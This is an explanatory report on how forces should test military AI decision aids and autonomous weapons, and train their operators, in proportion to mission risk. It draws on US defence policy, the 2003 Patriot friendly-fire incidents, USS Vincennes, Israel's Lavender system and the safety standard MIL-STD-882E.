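# Testing Military AI Systems and Training Their Operators in Proportion to Mission Risk

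## What operational testing, mission risk and calibrated reliance mean

In operational testing, typical users try out a complete military system under conditions as close to war as the testers can arrange. Armed forces have long tested aircraft, radars and missiles this way before buying them in quantity, and they now have to do the same for equipment that runs on artificial intelligence (AI). According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the United States Department of Defense is developing more than 300 AI projects, including tools that pick out targets, process surveillance and help commanders with tactical decisions.

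AI is harder to test than most earlier military technology. Engineers can read the decision rules that other engineers write for ordinary software, but a machine-learning model derives its rules from patterns in training data. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) warns testers that the model's behaviour often depends on operating conditions in ways that are hard to anticipate. For example, a model that finds vehicles reliably in desert photographs may do badly over snow. The operator adds a second uncertainty, because accepting every output passes on every mistake, while ignoring the output gains nothing from the system. Since no force has the time or money to test everything to the highest standard, forces must decide how much testing and training each use warrants. They also need some way to tell whether operators rely on the system as much as its performance justifies.

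### Decision aids and weapons

An AI-enabled system is any equipment or software that uses AI for some or all of its functions. For testing, it makes sense to treat the sensors, displays and data links as part of the system, because a slow link or a cluttered screen can prevent the crew from using a good model effectively.

Some of these systems, usually called decision-support systems, only inform or recommend, and a person accepts or rejects what they offer. A current example is Anthropic's Claude, a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce new text). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes such models helping American troops identify likely targets in conflicts like the war with Iran.

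An autonomous weapon goes further. The Department of Defense's 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, describes a weapon that can "select and engage targets" without further input from its operator once someone has switched it on. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that warships carry against incoming missiles, can work this way. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the policy under President Biden, told Schneider in the interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that when too many missiles approach at once, an operator can switch on an algorithm that targets and hits them automatically. He said about 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. Horowitz put fire-and-forget missiles in a separate, semi-autonomous class. A pilot decides that an enemy radar is a legitimate target and launches the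 missile, which later turns on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it without supervision.

Testers need to know at what point a human can still stop an error. An analyst can reject a bad recommendation. The Phalanx crew has seconds to switch the gun back to manual control, and Horowitz's pilot can do nothing after launch, so in both cases the human check has to come earlier, in the decision to activate or fire.

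Officials sometimes blur this distinction. A Defense Department official told NOTUS in June 2026 that a human operator has always been "in the loop" under Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapons. In 2021, a colonel had made the stronger claim that the policy required a person within the decision cycle to authorise each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* said he was wrong. CSIS was discussing the 2012 text, but Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the core of the directive did not change in the 2023 revision. The official's statement is true only in the loose sense that a person switches the weapon on and is responsible for the result.

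The line between the two kinds of system may also shift. In targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, the Pentagon foresees AI initiating actions that humans now initiate, while humans monitor, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

### Mission risk

Mission risk is how bad the consequences of an error would be in a given use, combined with how likely they are. The same software can therefore carry very different risks from one use to another.

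A hypothetical program, the launcher-finding aid, marks possible missile launchers in aerial images for an analyst. If the analyst uses the marks to decide which images to read first, a false mark wastes a minute. If a strike cell uses the same marks to choose targets, a false mark can lead to a strike that kills the driver of a fuel lorry, and a missed launcher can destroy a friendly base's runway. A risk grade is the level of mission risk that a force assigns to one such use, and it determines the testing and training required.

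The likelihood in the definition depends on the operating conditions, meaning the range of terrain, weather, sensors, targets, enemy action and workload in which the force intends to use the system. Evidence gathered under clear desert skies does not support a grade for using the system in wet forest where the enemy hides its launchers under netting.

Matching tests to risk is already US Department of Defense policy. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) directs test planners to assess the risk to the mission and use that assessment to set a "defensible scope" for the tests. That phrase leaves open the harder question of what scope is defensible at a given level of risk.

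### Developmental and operational tests

Engineers run developmental tests while building the system, to find faults and check that it meets its specification. For the launcher-finding aid, they would measure recall (the share of real launchers in the test images that the aid marks) and precision (the share of its marks that fall on real launchers). They would also check that the program runs at the required speed on the computer the unit will have.

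An operational test has typical users work with the complete system to determine whether a unit can do its mission with it. Under the Department of Defense's instruction, testers must use trained operators and a version of the system that represents what the force will field. The test conditions must include relevant extremes of environment and the threats the system would meet in service, and the scenarios must come from the force's plans for using it. An aid with excellent recall can fail this test for reasons that no set of test images would reveal. For example, the image link may saturate when three aircraft transmit at once, so the aid's marks reach the analyst after the launcher has driven away.

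Operational testers report on two main questions.

- Effectiveness: does the mission succeed? For the launcher-finding aid, this means that the unit finds launchers in time for someone to act, and does not send aircraft against lorries.
- Suitability: can the unit use the system and keep it working? A sergeant should be able to restart the aid after a crash, and the course should leave a new analyst able to operate it at three in the morning.

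Testers also examine survivability and lethality where relevant, partly through live fire tests. For AI systems, this testing includes attempts to deceive the model or corrupt its data.

Several American bodies share the work of testing. The programme office, which manages the purchase, runs developmental testing with the contractor, and the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering reviews the developmental test plans of programmes under central oversight. The services' own test agencies, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command and the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, run operational tests and are independent of the programme offices. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a civilian official who advises the Secretary of Defense, sits above these agencies. The Director chooses which systems come under central oversight, approves their operational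 test plans, monitors the tests and reports on them independently. A different official, the milestone decision authority, decides whether a programme proceeds.

Testers are separate from programme managers because a manager's budget and schedule depend on a good result, and a tester should have no such stake.

### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Trust is an operator's attitude toward an AI system, while reliance is what the operator does with its output. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper on British military command, treats trust as a set of positive expectations about how the AI will behave, without assuming that the machine has motives. The paper acknowledges that some scholars reject the word "trust" here because they think only something with intentions can earn or betray it. This dispute matters less to testers than it might seem, because they can observe reliance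 without having to measure trust. For example, a gunner may distrust a radar's classification of an incoming object but follow it anyway because he has ten seconds to act and no better information. The firing log would show that he fired, even if he reported his doubt in a questionnaire.

Calibrated reliance means following the system only when it is likely enough to be right, given the consequences of each kind of error. Testers can turn this definition into rates and thresholds. For example, an analyst might forward the launcher-finding aid's marks in clear daylight images but ask for a second sensor in haze, if tests have shown that the aid does worse there. Analysts need evidence about where the system fails, because one who has never learned that haze is a problem has no reason to treat hazy images differently.

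Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance warrants, as when a watch officer stops comparing the aid's marks with the images after a quiet week. It leads to two kinds of error. An analyst makes a commission error when she acts on wrong advice, such as when she reports a fuel lorry as a launcher because the aid marked it. She makes an omission error when she fails to act because the system gave no alert, such as when she overlooks a launcher in plain view that the aid left unmarked.

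Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting output that should have been followed. For example, a missile-warning crew that sat through two false alarms in the morning might ignore a correct warning in the afternoon. Instructors have to keep both faults in mind, because a course that dwells only on the machine's mistakes may eliminate a crew's automation bias by teaching it to ignore the machine.

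### Why testing and training belong together

Forces accept many decision aids on the grounds that a person will check the output. The person then serves as a safety device, and a force would normally find out how often a safety device works before installing it.

The analyst's check can greatly change how many false targets reach the strike cell. Suppose the launcher-finding aid produces 1,000 marks in a week and 50 are wrong, a precision of 95 per cent. An analyst who catches 40 of the errors lets ten false targets through, while one who catches only ten lets 40 through. The danger to people on the ground is four times as great in the second case. The analysts may also reject some of the 950 correct marks. Testing the software alone would reveal neither problem.

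Under the Department of Defense's manual, testers evaluate, among other things, whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent a bad outcome. How well users do this depends heavily on their training, so the results are evidence only about operators with similar training. If the operators in a test had three weeks of instruction and the service later cuts the course to two days, it will be fielding a combination of people and machine that nobody has tested.

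Training also depends on testing. Operators most need to learn where the system tends to fail, and before the system enters service, that knowledge comes mainly from testing. Balis and O'Neill argue that commanders and operators need training and experience in how to trust a model's inputs, process and outputs, and that more human oversight of the technology will not by itself prevent misuse. They drew on published literature and interviews and ran no experiment, so their paper supports the aim of such training more than any particular method.

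An autonomous weapon may produce no individual output for a person to check. Testing and training must then focus on the commander's judgement about whether to activate the weapon in a particular place, against particular targets, given the other aircraft or vehicles nearby.

### The main rules

Four documents matter most. Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. For certain weapons, it also requires senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding. Instruction 5000.98 covers operational and live fire testing of military equipment in general, and requires trained operators, realistic conditions and a scope that reflects risk. Manual 5000.101 applies the instruction to AI and adds requirements for data,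 models and the people who work with them. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than fifty states have endorsed, has no legal force. It calls on states to give military AI explicit, well-defined uses, to test it rigorously within those uses throughout its life, and to train the people who use it or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias.

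The directive is the document most clearly due for change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days (by early September) and a review every year after that. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the Secretary of Defense that a rapid revision could compress testing. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried, because he trusts the military to put reliability first. Anyone who has to comply with the directive should check whether a new text has replaced the January 2023 version. The memorandum does not name the instruction or the manual, but they may also change because it orders the department to bring all its relevant policies into line.

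These rules fit the newest decision aids poorly. The directive covers weapons, and a language model that only suggests targets to an analyst is not a weapon. The manual covers AI, but its December 2024 text excludes generative AI, which includes Claude, until test procedures for it mature. Instruction 5000.98 still applies when the Department of Defense buys such a model through its acquisition system, and it requires a realistic test with trained operators. For the AI-specific parts of that test, testers have to adapt methods that the department wrote mainly for supervised learning, the older approach used in the launcher-finding aid, in which a model learns from examples that people have already labelled.

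## Wartime cases in which crews trusted or distrusted a system wrongly

The best evidence on how operators misjudge automation in combat comes from air defence. The two main systems, the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis, ran on rules programmed by engineers rather than on machine learning. Their crews still had to decide quickly whether to act on a classification shown on a screen, as users of AI do now. AI targeting tools in Gaza and Iran raise the same problem on a larger scale, but much less is publicly known about them.

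### Patriot and the British Tornado

A Patriot battery uses radar to track objects in the air, and its software classifies each one, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. In semi-automatic mode the battery launches only when an operator authorises it, but in automatic mode it launches unless an operator stops it.

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew's display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which the equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got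 no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed the pilot and navigator.

A Royal Air Force board of inquiry traced the accident to a long chain of faults:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The board thought they should have been much narrower, based on what Iraq was known to have.
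- The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The check on the ground had found nothing wrong.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and so saw little of the wider air traffic.
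- Training had concentrated on generic threats. It had paid too little attention to the Iraqi threat and to recognising false alarms.

US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed their procedures and fired in perceived self-defence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board criticised the rules of engagement, which were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft once the software had misclassified it.

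The board also criticised the firing doctrine. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

### The F/A-18 and the launchers on standby

After the Tornado accident, commanders kept Patriot batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that a battery could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". They apparently wanted a second look before any launch. This account comes from *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

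The arrangement failed within two weeks. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference created a false ballistic-missile track on the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker and, with no ballistic missile to find, hit a US Navy F/A-18 that CBS News described as on a bombing run near Karbala. The strike killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

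Hawley gives no exact decision time. He writes that the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the evidence looked clearer afterwards than at the time and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Ricks (2004) reports in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that Central Command eventually decided no disciplinary action was warranted.

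The procedure seems to have been the main fault. Commanders had added a human check during the war, and it worked only if everyone remembered that an order to get ready was also an order to fire.

After the second accident, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, overcorrected, removing the risk of over-reliance by giving up much of Patriot's protection. It barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

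### What the Army knew before 2003

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because the alternative was a nuclear strike. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and misidentification is more likely. Hawley took part in early studies that found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the mode.

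That caution faded after the 1991 Gulf War. The Army believed that Patriot had done well in automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, although outside analysts disputed its success. The Army then reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that in a series of operational tests, Patriot's software misclassified some of the objects it tracked. This was the weakness that would matter most, but developers did not fully correct it, and nobody used the results to update operator training or procedures. The tests had revealed the problem, but the Army did not make sure operators knew about it and let crews go on believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

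As designers automated more of Patriot, operators became responsible for whatever the software could not handle. Hawley found that neither designers nor testers had paid much attention to what those tasks were or whether people could reasonably perform them. The general who commissioned his study described the operator's day as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, so he had some reason to see the accidents as proof he was right. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, reached similar conclusions. It found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software and run a largely automatic process, which suited heavy missile attacks but not the war in Iraq. Over 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft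 flew about 41,000 sorties.

With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very accurate classifier would often raise false alarms. If, for example, the software mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would show about four false missiles over the campaign alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the missiles on the screen would be friendly aircraft. Operators who knew only that the software was right about 99.99 per cent of aircraft would not know how unreliable the missile symbol was.

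The board also found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had gathered enough support for a lasting fix.

The Army has since added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that the same kinds of errors still occurred in operational tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

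### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

In 1988 a crew made the opposite error and acted against correct information. On 3 July the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian vessels when Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled passenger flight, took off and climbed towards the cruiser. The crew had reason to expect an attack, because an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, USS Stark, the year before, and intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend.

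Vincennes was one of the first ships with Aegis, which combines radar, computers and missiles to defend against air attack. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that the system correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew reported a descending military aircraft, which would fit an attack. The Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The ship's missiles killed all 290 people aboard the aircraft.

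The crew may not have distrusted Aegis. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. But in *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that the crew rejected the system's output, and use the case to show that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias.

To prevent a repetition, testers have to find out what operators saw as well as what they did, because a sailor who never notices that the altitude figure is rising and one who notices but disbelieves it would give the captain the same wrong report. The first sailor has not distrusted the figure, and a clearer display might help him. The second needs to learn how often the system is right.

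On either reading, the crew's judgement failed under extreme stress. The published comparison is less informative about whether training or display design made that failure more likely.

### How the Army and Navy used similar systems

Patriot and Aegis can both identify a threat and fire at it automatically unless a person intervenes. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compared the two systems to show how an organisation can encourage or discourage reliance on similar technology.

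| | Patriot (US Army) | Aegis (US Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred practice | Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Doctrine and training favour decisions by people |
| Identifying an object | The software can assign an identity automatically, and crews tended to accept it | Several qualified sailors take part, and can identify an object manually even in an automatic mode |
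| Training | Investigators criticised rote drills that left little room for judgement | A 1991 manual warned that IFF equipment might malfunction |
| Fatal error | Crews acted on false missile tracks | The crew acted against correct data about an airliner |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach rules out accidents. Their account of Patriot also shows why requiring a person's approval is not enough. In some of the 2003 incidents, the battery was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the engagement of a misidentified object. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

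The comparison is less reliable as an explanation of the accidents. The Navy manual appeared three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned. The two systems also defended different things in different wars, and each had very few accidents to compare. Differences in training may have mattered less than the circumstances.

Although the Navy taught its operators that equipment breaks down, the manual could still lead them to shoot at a friendly contact whose IFF had failed. It advised crews who received no correct reply to send aircraft to look at the contact, but to assume it was an enemy if time was short. The Patriot crew drew much the same conclusion when the Tornado failed to answer.

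The Navy's approach has not ended friendly fire. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 during operations against the Houthis in Yemen. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the accident to many problems, some systemic, and describes crews under stress after drones and missiles attacked earlier than expected.

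### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The Israeli army has used two AI systems to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants: Gospel, which mainly proposes buildings, and Lavender, which proposes people. A reviewer may therefore have to check a long list of recommendations that arrived together, whereas an air-defence crew usually judges one approaching object at a time.

The most serious allegations come from an article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in the Israeli magazine +972 in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him about Lavender's use early in the war. According to the article, the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and the army knew that about 10 per cent of its identifications were wrong. The article also says that officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly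 to check that the person was male. If both numbers are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though the army did not strike everyone on the list.

The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said its information systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues (2026), citing a 2024 article by Elizabeth Dwoskin, write that early reports of reviewers checking Lavender's output in seconds were probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

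Lowering a system's confidence threshold can greatly increase errors even when the software stays the same. In a hypothetical example, a system scores people by how likely they are to be combatants, and commanders at first consider only the 1,000 people with the highest scores, of whom 50 are civilians. They then lower the threshold and add another 1,000 people, of whom 300 are civilians. The list now contains 350 civilians, and its error rate has risen from 5 to 17.5 per cent. An analyst who follows the new threshold may pass on seven times as many errors without relying on the system any more than before.

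The failure therefore lies in a different part of the process in each account, though both accounts could be true. If officers had 20 seconds for each person, the procedure left too little time for a real check. If commanders knowingly accepted a high error rate, the main question is whether their judgement was defensible, and training analysts to be more sceptical would do little to fix the problem.

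The evidence about Lavender is inconclusive. Abraham relied on anonymous officers, the army had an interest in denying their claims, and Kahn and colleagues deal with the dispute in a footnote. The British board that investigated the Tornado had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and witness statements from both countries. A comparable investigation of Lavender would need the system's scores, the thresholds used on each date and a record of how long reviewers spent on each case.

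### Maven and the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System helps American forces identify targets by combining computer vision and other machine learning with data from many sources. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it before 2026 to match the performance of a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff.

According to reports, US Central Command used Maven extensively in the 2026 war with Iran, senior commanders received information for their decisions in minutes that had once taken hours or days, and American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

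If 20 people using Maven can do the work of 2,000, each of them is responsible for about a hundred times as much of the result. The larger staff would have caught some errors because more people handled the information. With Maven, either the software has to catch those errors or the remaining staff need enough time to look for them. Speed alone is not evidence that anyone relied on Maven too much, and the public accounts do not include how long reviewers spent on each target or how often they rejected one.

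A strike on an elementary school in the city of Minab raises the most serious known question about American targeting in the war. It killed an estimated 120 children, according to the Bloomberg report that NDTV carried in June 2026. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. The Pentagon had announced an investigation, but the report gave no findings and did not attribute the strike to AI. Central Command used Maven widely elsewhere, but that is not evidence that Maven or any other AI system selected the school.

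To find the failure, investigators would need to know who or what proposed the target, how old the maps and images were, and whether anyone compared them with a current source. An outdated map could cause a mistake by a human planner just as easily as by a computer program. Some targeting experts hope automation could help prevent such mistakes. For example, software could compare a proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything unusual for a person to review.

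Having officers formally in charge of the Patriot batteries in 2003 did not prevent their crews from firing at friendly aircraft. A Pentagon official described a similar arrangement for the department's AI, telling Bloomberg that commanders remain in charge of every decision and that the AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

### Why accidents give no failure rate

Estimates of how dangerous the Patriot system was depend on what its accidents are compared with. Hawley counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the 2003 war, of which two hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent. Compared with the coalition's 41,000 sorties, the rate is about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, which would make the rate far lower.

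All three calculations are valid, but for different purposes. A commander deciding how much scrutiny a launch needs should focus on the 18 per cent, while a pilot would care more about the risk on each flight. An engineer assessing the classifier would want to know how often it mistook an aircraft for a missile, including when nobody fired.

None of these figures measures how well the crews judged when to trust their systems. That would require knowing how many wrong classifications the crews received and how many they caught. Accident inquiries rarely record how many were caught, because nobody investigates when an operator correctly holds fire and the aircraft lands safely. For the 1991 war, Hawley could offer only anecdotal reports of close calls.

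Hawley writes that specialists in his field can predict very well what kinds of errors people will make with automation, but are very weak at predicting when and how often. Accidents are therefore most useful for choosing what to test. A tester could give a crew a friendly aircraft with a dead IFF transponder, or a false missile track after hours of inactivity. To estimate how often crews would fail, the tester would have to repeat such situations and count both the errors the crews caught and the ones they missed.

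## Grading the risk of a mission and the rigour it calls for

Testers can learn what to look for from past accidents, but a force has to decide how much to test a system before it causes one. It must estimate the harm the system could do and match the testing and training to that harm. The estimate applies to a particular use of the system, so one model can have two grades if it is used in two ways.

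### From a use to a grade

A team that includes an operator, an engineer and a tester can work through six steps.

1. Name the use. Write down who will receive the output, what they will decide with it and in which operating conditions. "Finds launchers" describes a capability. "Helps a brigade's image analysts decide which pictures to open first" describes a use.
2. List the errors. Include wrong outputs, missing outputs, late outputs and correct outputs that a tired operator could misread.
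3. Rate the severity of each error by the worst outcome that could realistically follow if nobody caught it.
4. Ask what stands between the error and the harm. There may be time to notice it, a second source of information, a way to undo the action or a person able to check.
5. Assign the grade from the most dangerous error on the list. Averaging it with ten harmless ones would hide it.
6. Read off the duties that come with the grade.

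Nobody knows how likely a system is to err until it has been tested. The cautious approach is to assume that each error will occur and to count only protections that have been shown to work. Test results can lower the risk grade later.

The scale below is illustrative, and a force could reasonably set the boundaries between grades differently. The number of test cases each grade needs is a separate statistical question.

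| Grade | When it applies | Duties before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Low | An error costs time or money, and someone can put it right | Check the developer's results on the unit's own data, and tell users the known faults |
| Medium | An error could injure someone or spoil a mission, or it could kill but measured protections stop nearly all such errors | Test the model on data its developer has never seen, run an operational test with typical users, and train them on the known faults |
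| High | An error could kill, and the protections are weak, absent or unmeasured | Do all of this in extreme conditions and against enemy deception, measure how often operators catch errors, and get a senior official's approval |

### Three worked examples

A supply office uses a model to predict how many hydraulic pumps a helicopter squadron will need next quarter. A forecast that is too high ties up money in unused pumps, and one that is too low leaves helicopters waiting for parts. The office has weeks to notice an error, can compare the forecast with the mechanics' requests, and can order more pumps, so the risk grade is low.

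The risk would rise if the squadron went to sea for six months and could not reorder. It would rise much further if mechanics used the model to decide whether a worn pump could stay in a helicopter for another hundred hours, because an error could then bring the aircraft down.

The launcher-finding aid draws a box around each object in an aerial photograph that resembles a missile launcher and gives the box a score between 0 and 1. It is not connected to any weapon.

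In the aid's mildest use, analysts open the images with the highest scores first. False marks then do little harm, but a launcher that the aid misses goes to the bottom of the pile, and analysts who usually get through only half the pile may never see it. A low risk grade is therefore justified only if the unit reads every image in time to act or has some other way to find what the aid missed.

The strike cell's risk grade starts at high because a false mark can kill. Launchers move, so the cell may have only minutes to check a mark, and it cannot undo a strike. The remaining protections are a second sensor, if one is available, and an analyst, though nobody has measured how well the analyst catches errors.

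A ship's automatic point-defence gun, such as the Phalanx, gets a high risk grade because it could hit a friendly helicopter, fail to fire at a missile, or drop rounds on a nearby vessel, and the crew has only seconds to intervene. The friendly aircraft's identification equipment may also be broken, as the Tornado's was in 2003.

The main protection is the commander's decision to switch the gun on. A high risk grade doesn't rule out having the weapon, since a missile that gets through could kill much of the crew. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* exempts some supervised weapons of this kind from senior review when they defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks, but these weapons still need testing.

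### The American safety standard

Engineers on American military programmes manage hazards under *MIL-STD-882E*, the Department of Defense's system safety standard. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists Change 1, dated 27 September 2023, as the current revision.

Engineers assess most hazards by combining severity with probability. For software, the standard replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has. Its reason, as quoted by LDRA, a company that sells software-testing tools, is that engineers cannot estimate the reliability of software as they do for hardware. A pump wears out at a measurable rate, while a programming fault has no effect until the right inputs arrive.

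Severity has four levels. Catastrophic harm includes death or permanent total disability, and critical harm includes permanent partial disability. Marginal harm makes someone miss at least a day of work, and negligible harm makes them miss less than that. The levels also cover damage to property and the environment. The matrix gives each combination of severity and control a number from 1 to 5, called the software criticality index, where 1 is the strictest.

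| What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: controls hazardous equipment with no safe chance to intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: controls it with time for an independent safeguard to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault-tolerant: issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
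| Influential: informs an operator's decision, but the operator need not act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. They can omit the code analysis at index 2, and also the design analysis at index 3. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work once safety engineers have confirmed that the software belongs at that index. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) gives guidance on meeting these requirements. A programme that does not complete the required tasks must record a risk against the hazard, and that risk is highest at index 1.

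The point-defence gun gets index 1. Engineers do not have to determine whether a sailor would have time to stop it, because the top two rows both give index 1 when people could die. The launcher-finding aid in the strike cell could get index 3 as influential software, but it would get index 1 if its marks went straight to a weapon. Because an analyst is present, the programme does not have to analyse the aid's design and code.

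The standard fits machine learning awkwardly because reading a trained model's code reveals little about what the model will do. The Department of Defense's AI manual partly fills this gap by requiring data cards and model cards, which are documents that describe each dataset and each model. The standard's reason for setting probability aside is also weaker for machine learning, since testers can measure how often a classifier errs in given operating conditions.

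Another gap is that the standard deals with accidents, so it is better suited to grading a mistaken strike on a fuel lorry than the aid's failure to spot a launcher that the enemy then fired. A team that used only the standard could grade one of the aid's two main errors and overlook the other.

### How a risk matrix can mislead

A matrix puts very different risks in the same box. One death and a hundred deaths both count as catastrophic in the standard.

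Wide boxes can even reverse the order of two risks. Suppose a matrix separates low from high probability at 1 per cent. One error has a 0.9 per cent chance of killing 100 people, and another has a 2 per cent chance of killing ten. The expected loss is 0.9 deaths for the first and 0.2 for the second, but the matrix ranks the second higher because its probability is above 1 per cent.

Assessors should count errors over a whole deployment and across every unit that has the system. If one mark in 10,000 from the launcher-finding aid leads to a wrong strike, an assessor might call the error remote, but at 1,000 marks a week it would happen about five times a year. Assessors should also be suspicious when a programme divides one hazard into several smaller ones, since each may then fall into a lower risk category although the total danger is the same.

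A risk matrix is still useful because it requires a team to write down its reasons where others can challenge them, and because it is quick enough to apply to dozens of systems. For the few systems near the top of the scale, the team should record the estimated numbers beside the grade so that a reviewer can see the detail the grade leaves out.

### Whether a human check should lower the grade

The standard's leniency towards software that only informs people is justified. If the model and the analyst make mistakes independently, both have to fail before an error does harm. Suppose the launcher-finding aid produces 50 wrong marks in a week, and an analyst who saw the same objects without any marks would mistake one in ten for a launcher. Only five errors would get through. The analyst provides safety that the software would otherwise have to provide. Without some leniency of this kind, engineers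 would also have to examine in depth almost every program a soldier consults before doing something dangerous, including maps and weather forecasts.

Analysts often do not judge independently. A lorry carrying a long pipe under netting may fool both the model and the analyst because it looks like a launcher. The model's mark can also sway her, which is called automation bias. If she accepts 30 of the 50 wrong marks, her check removes less than half of the errors, but the matrix still rates the aid just as leniently. Some Patriot operators gave approvals of this kind in 2003.

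CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that forces treat the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike as itself a weapon system. If forces graded targeting aids on that basis, a person's approval would do much less to lower the risk grade. Programmes would no longer get lower risk grades they hadn't earned, but a programme that got no credit for human review would have less reason to pay for enough analysts, or to give them a second sensor and time to use it.

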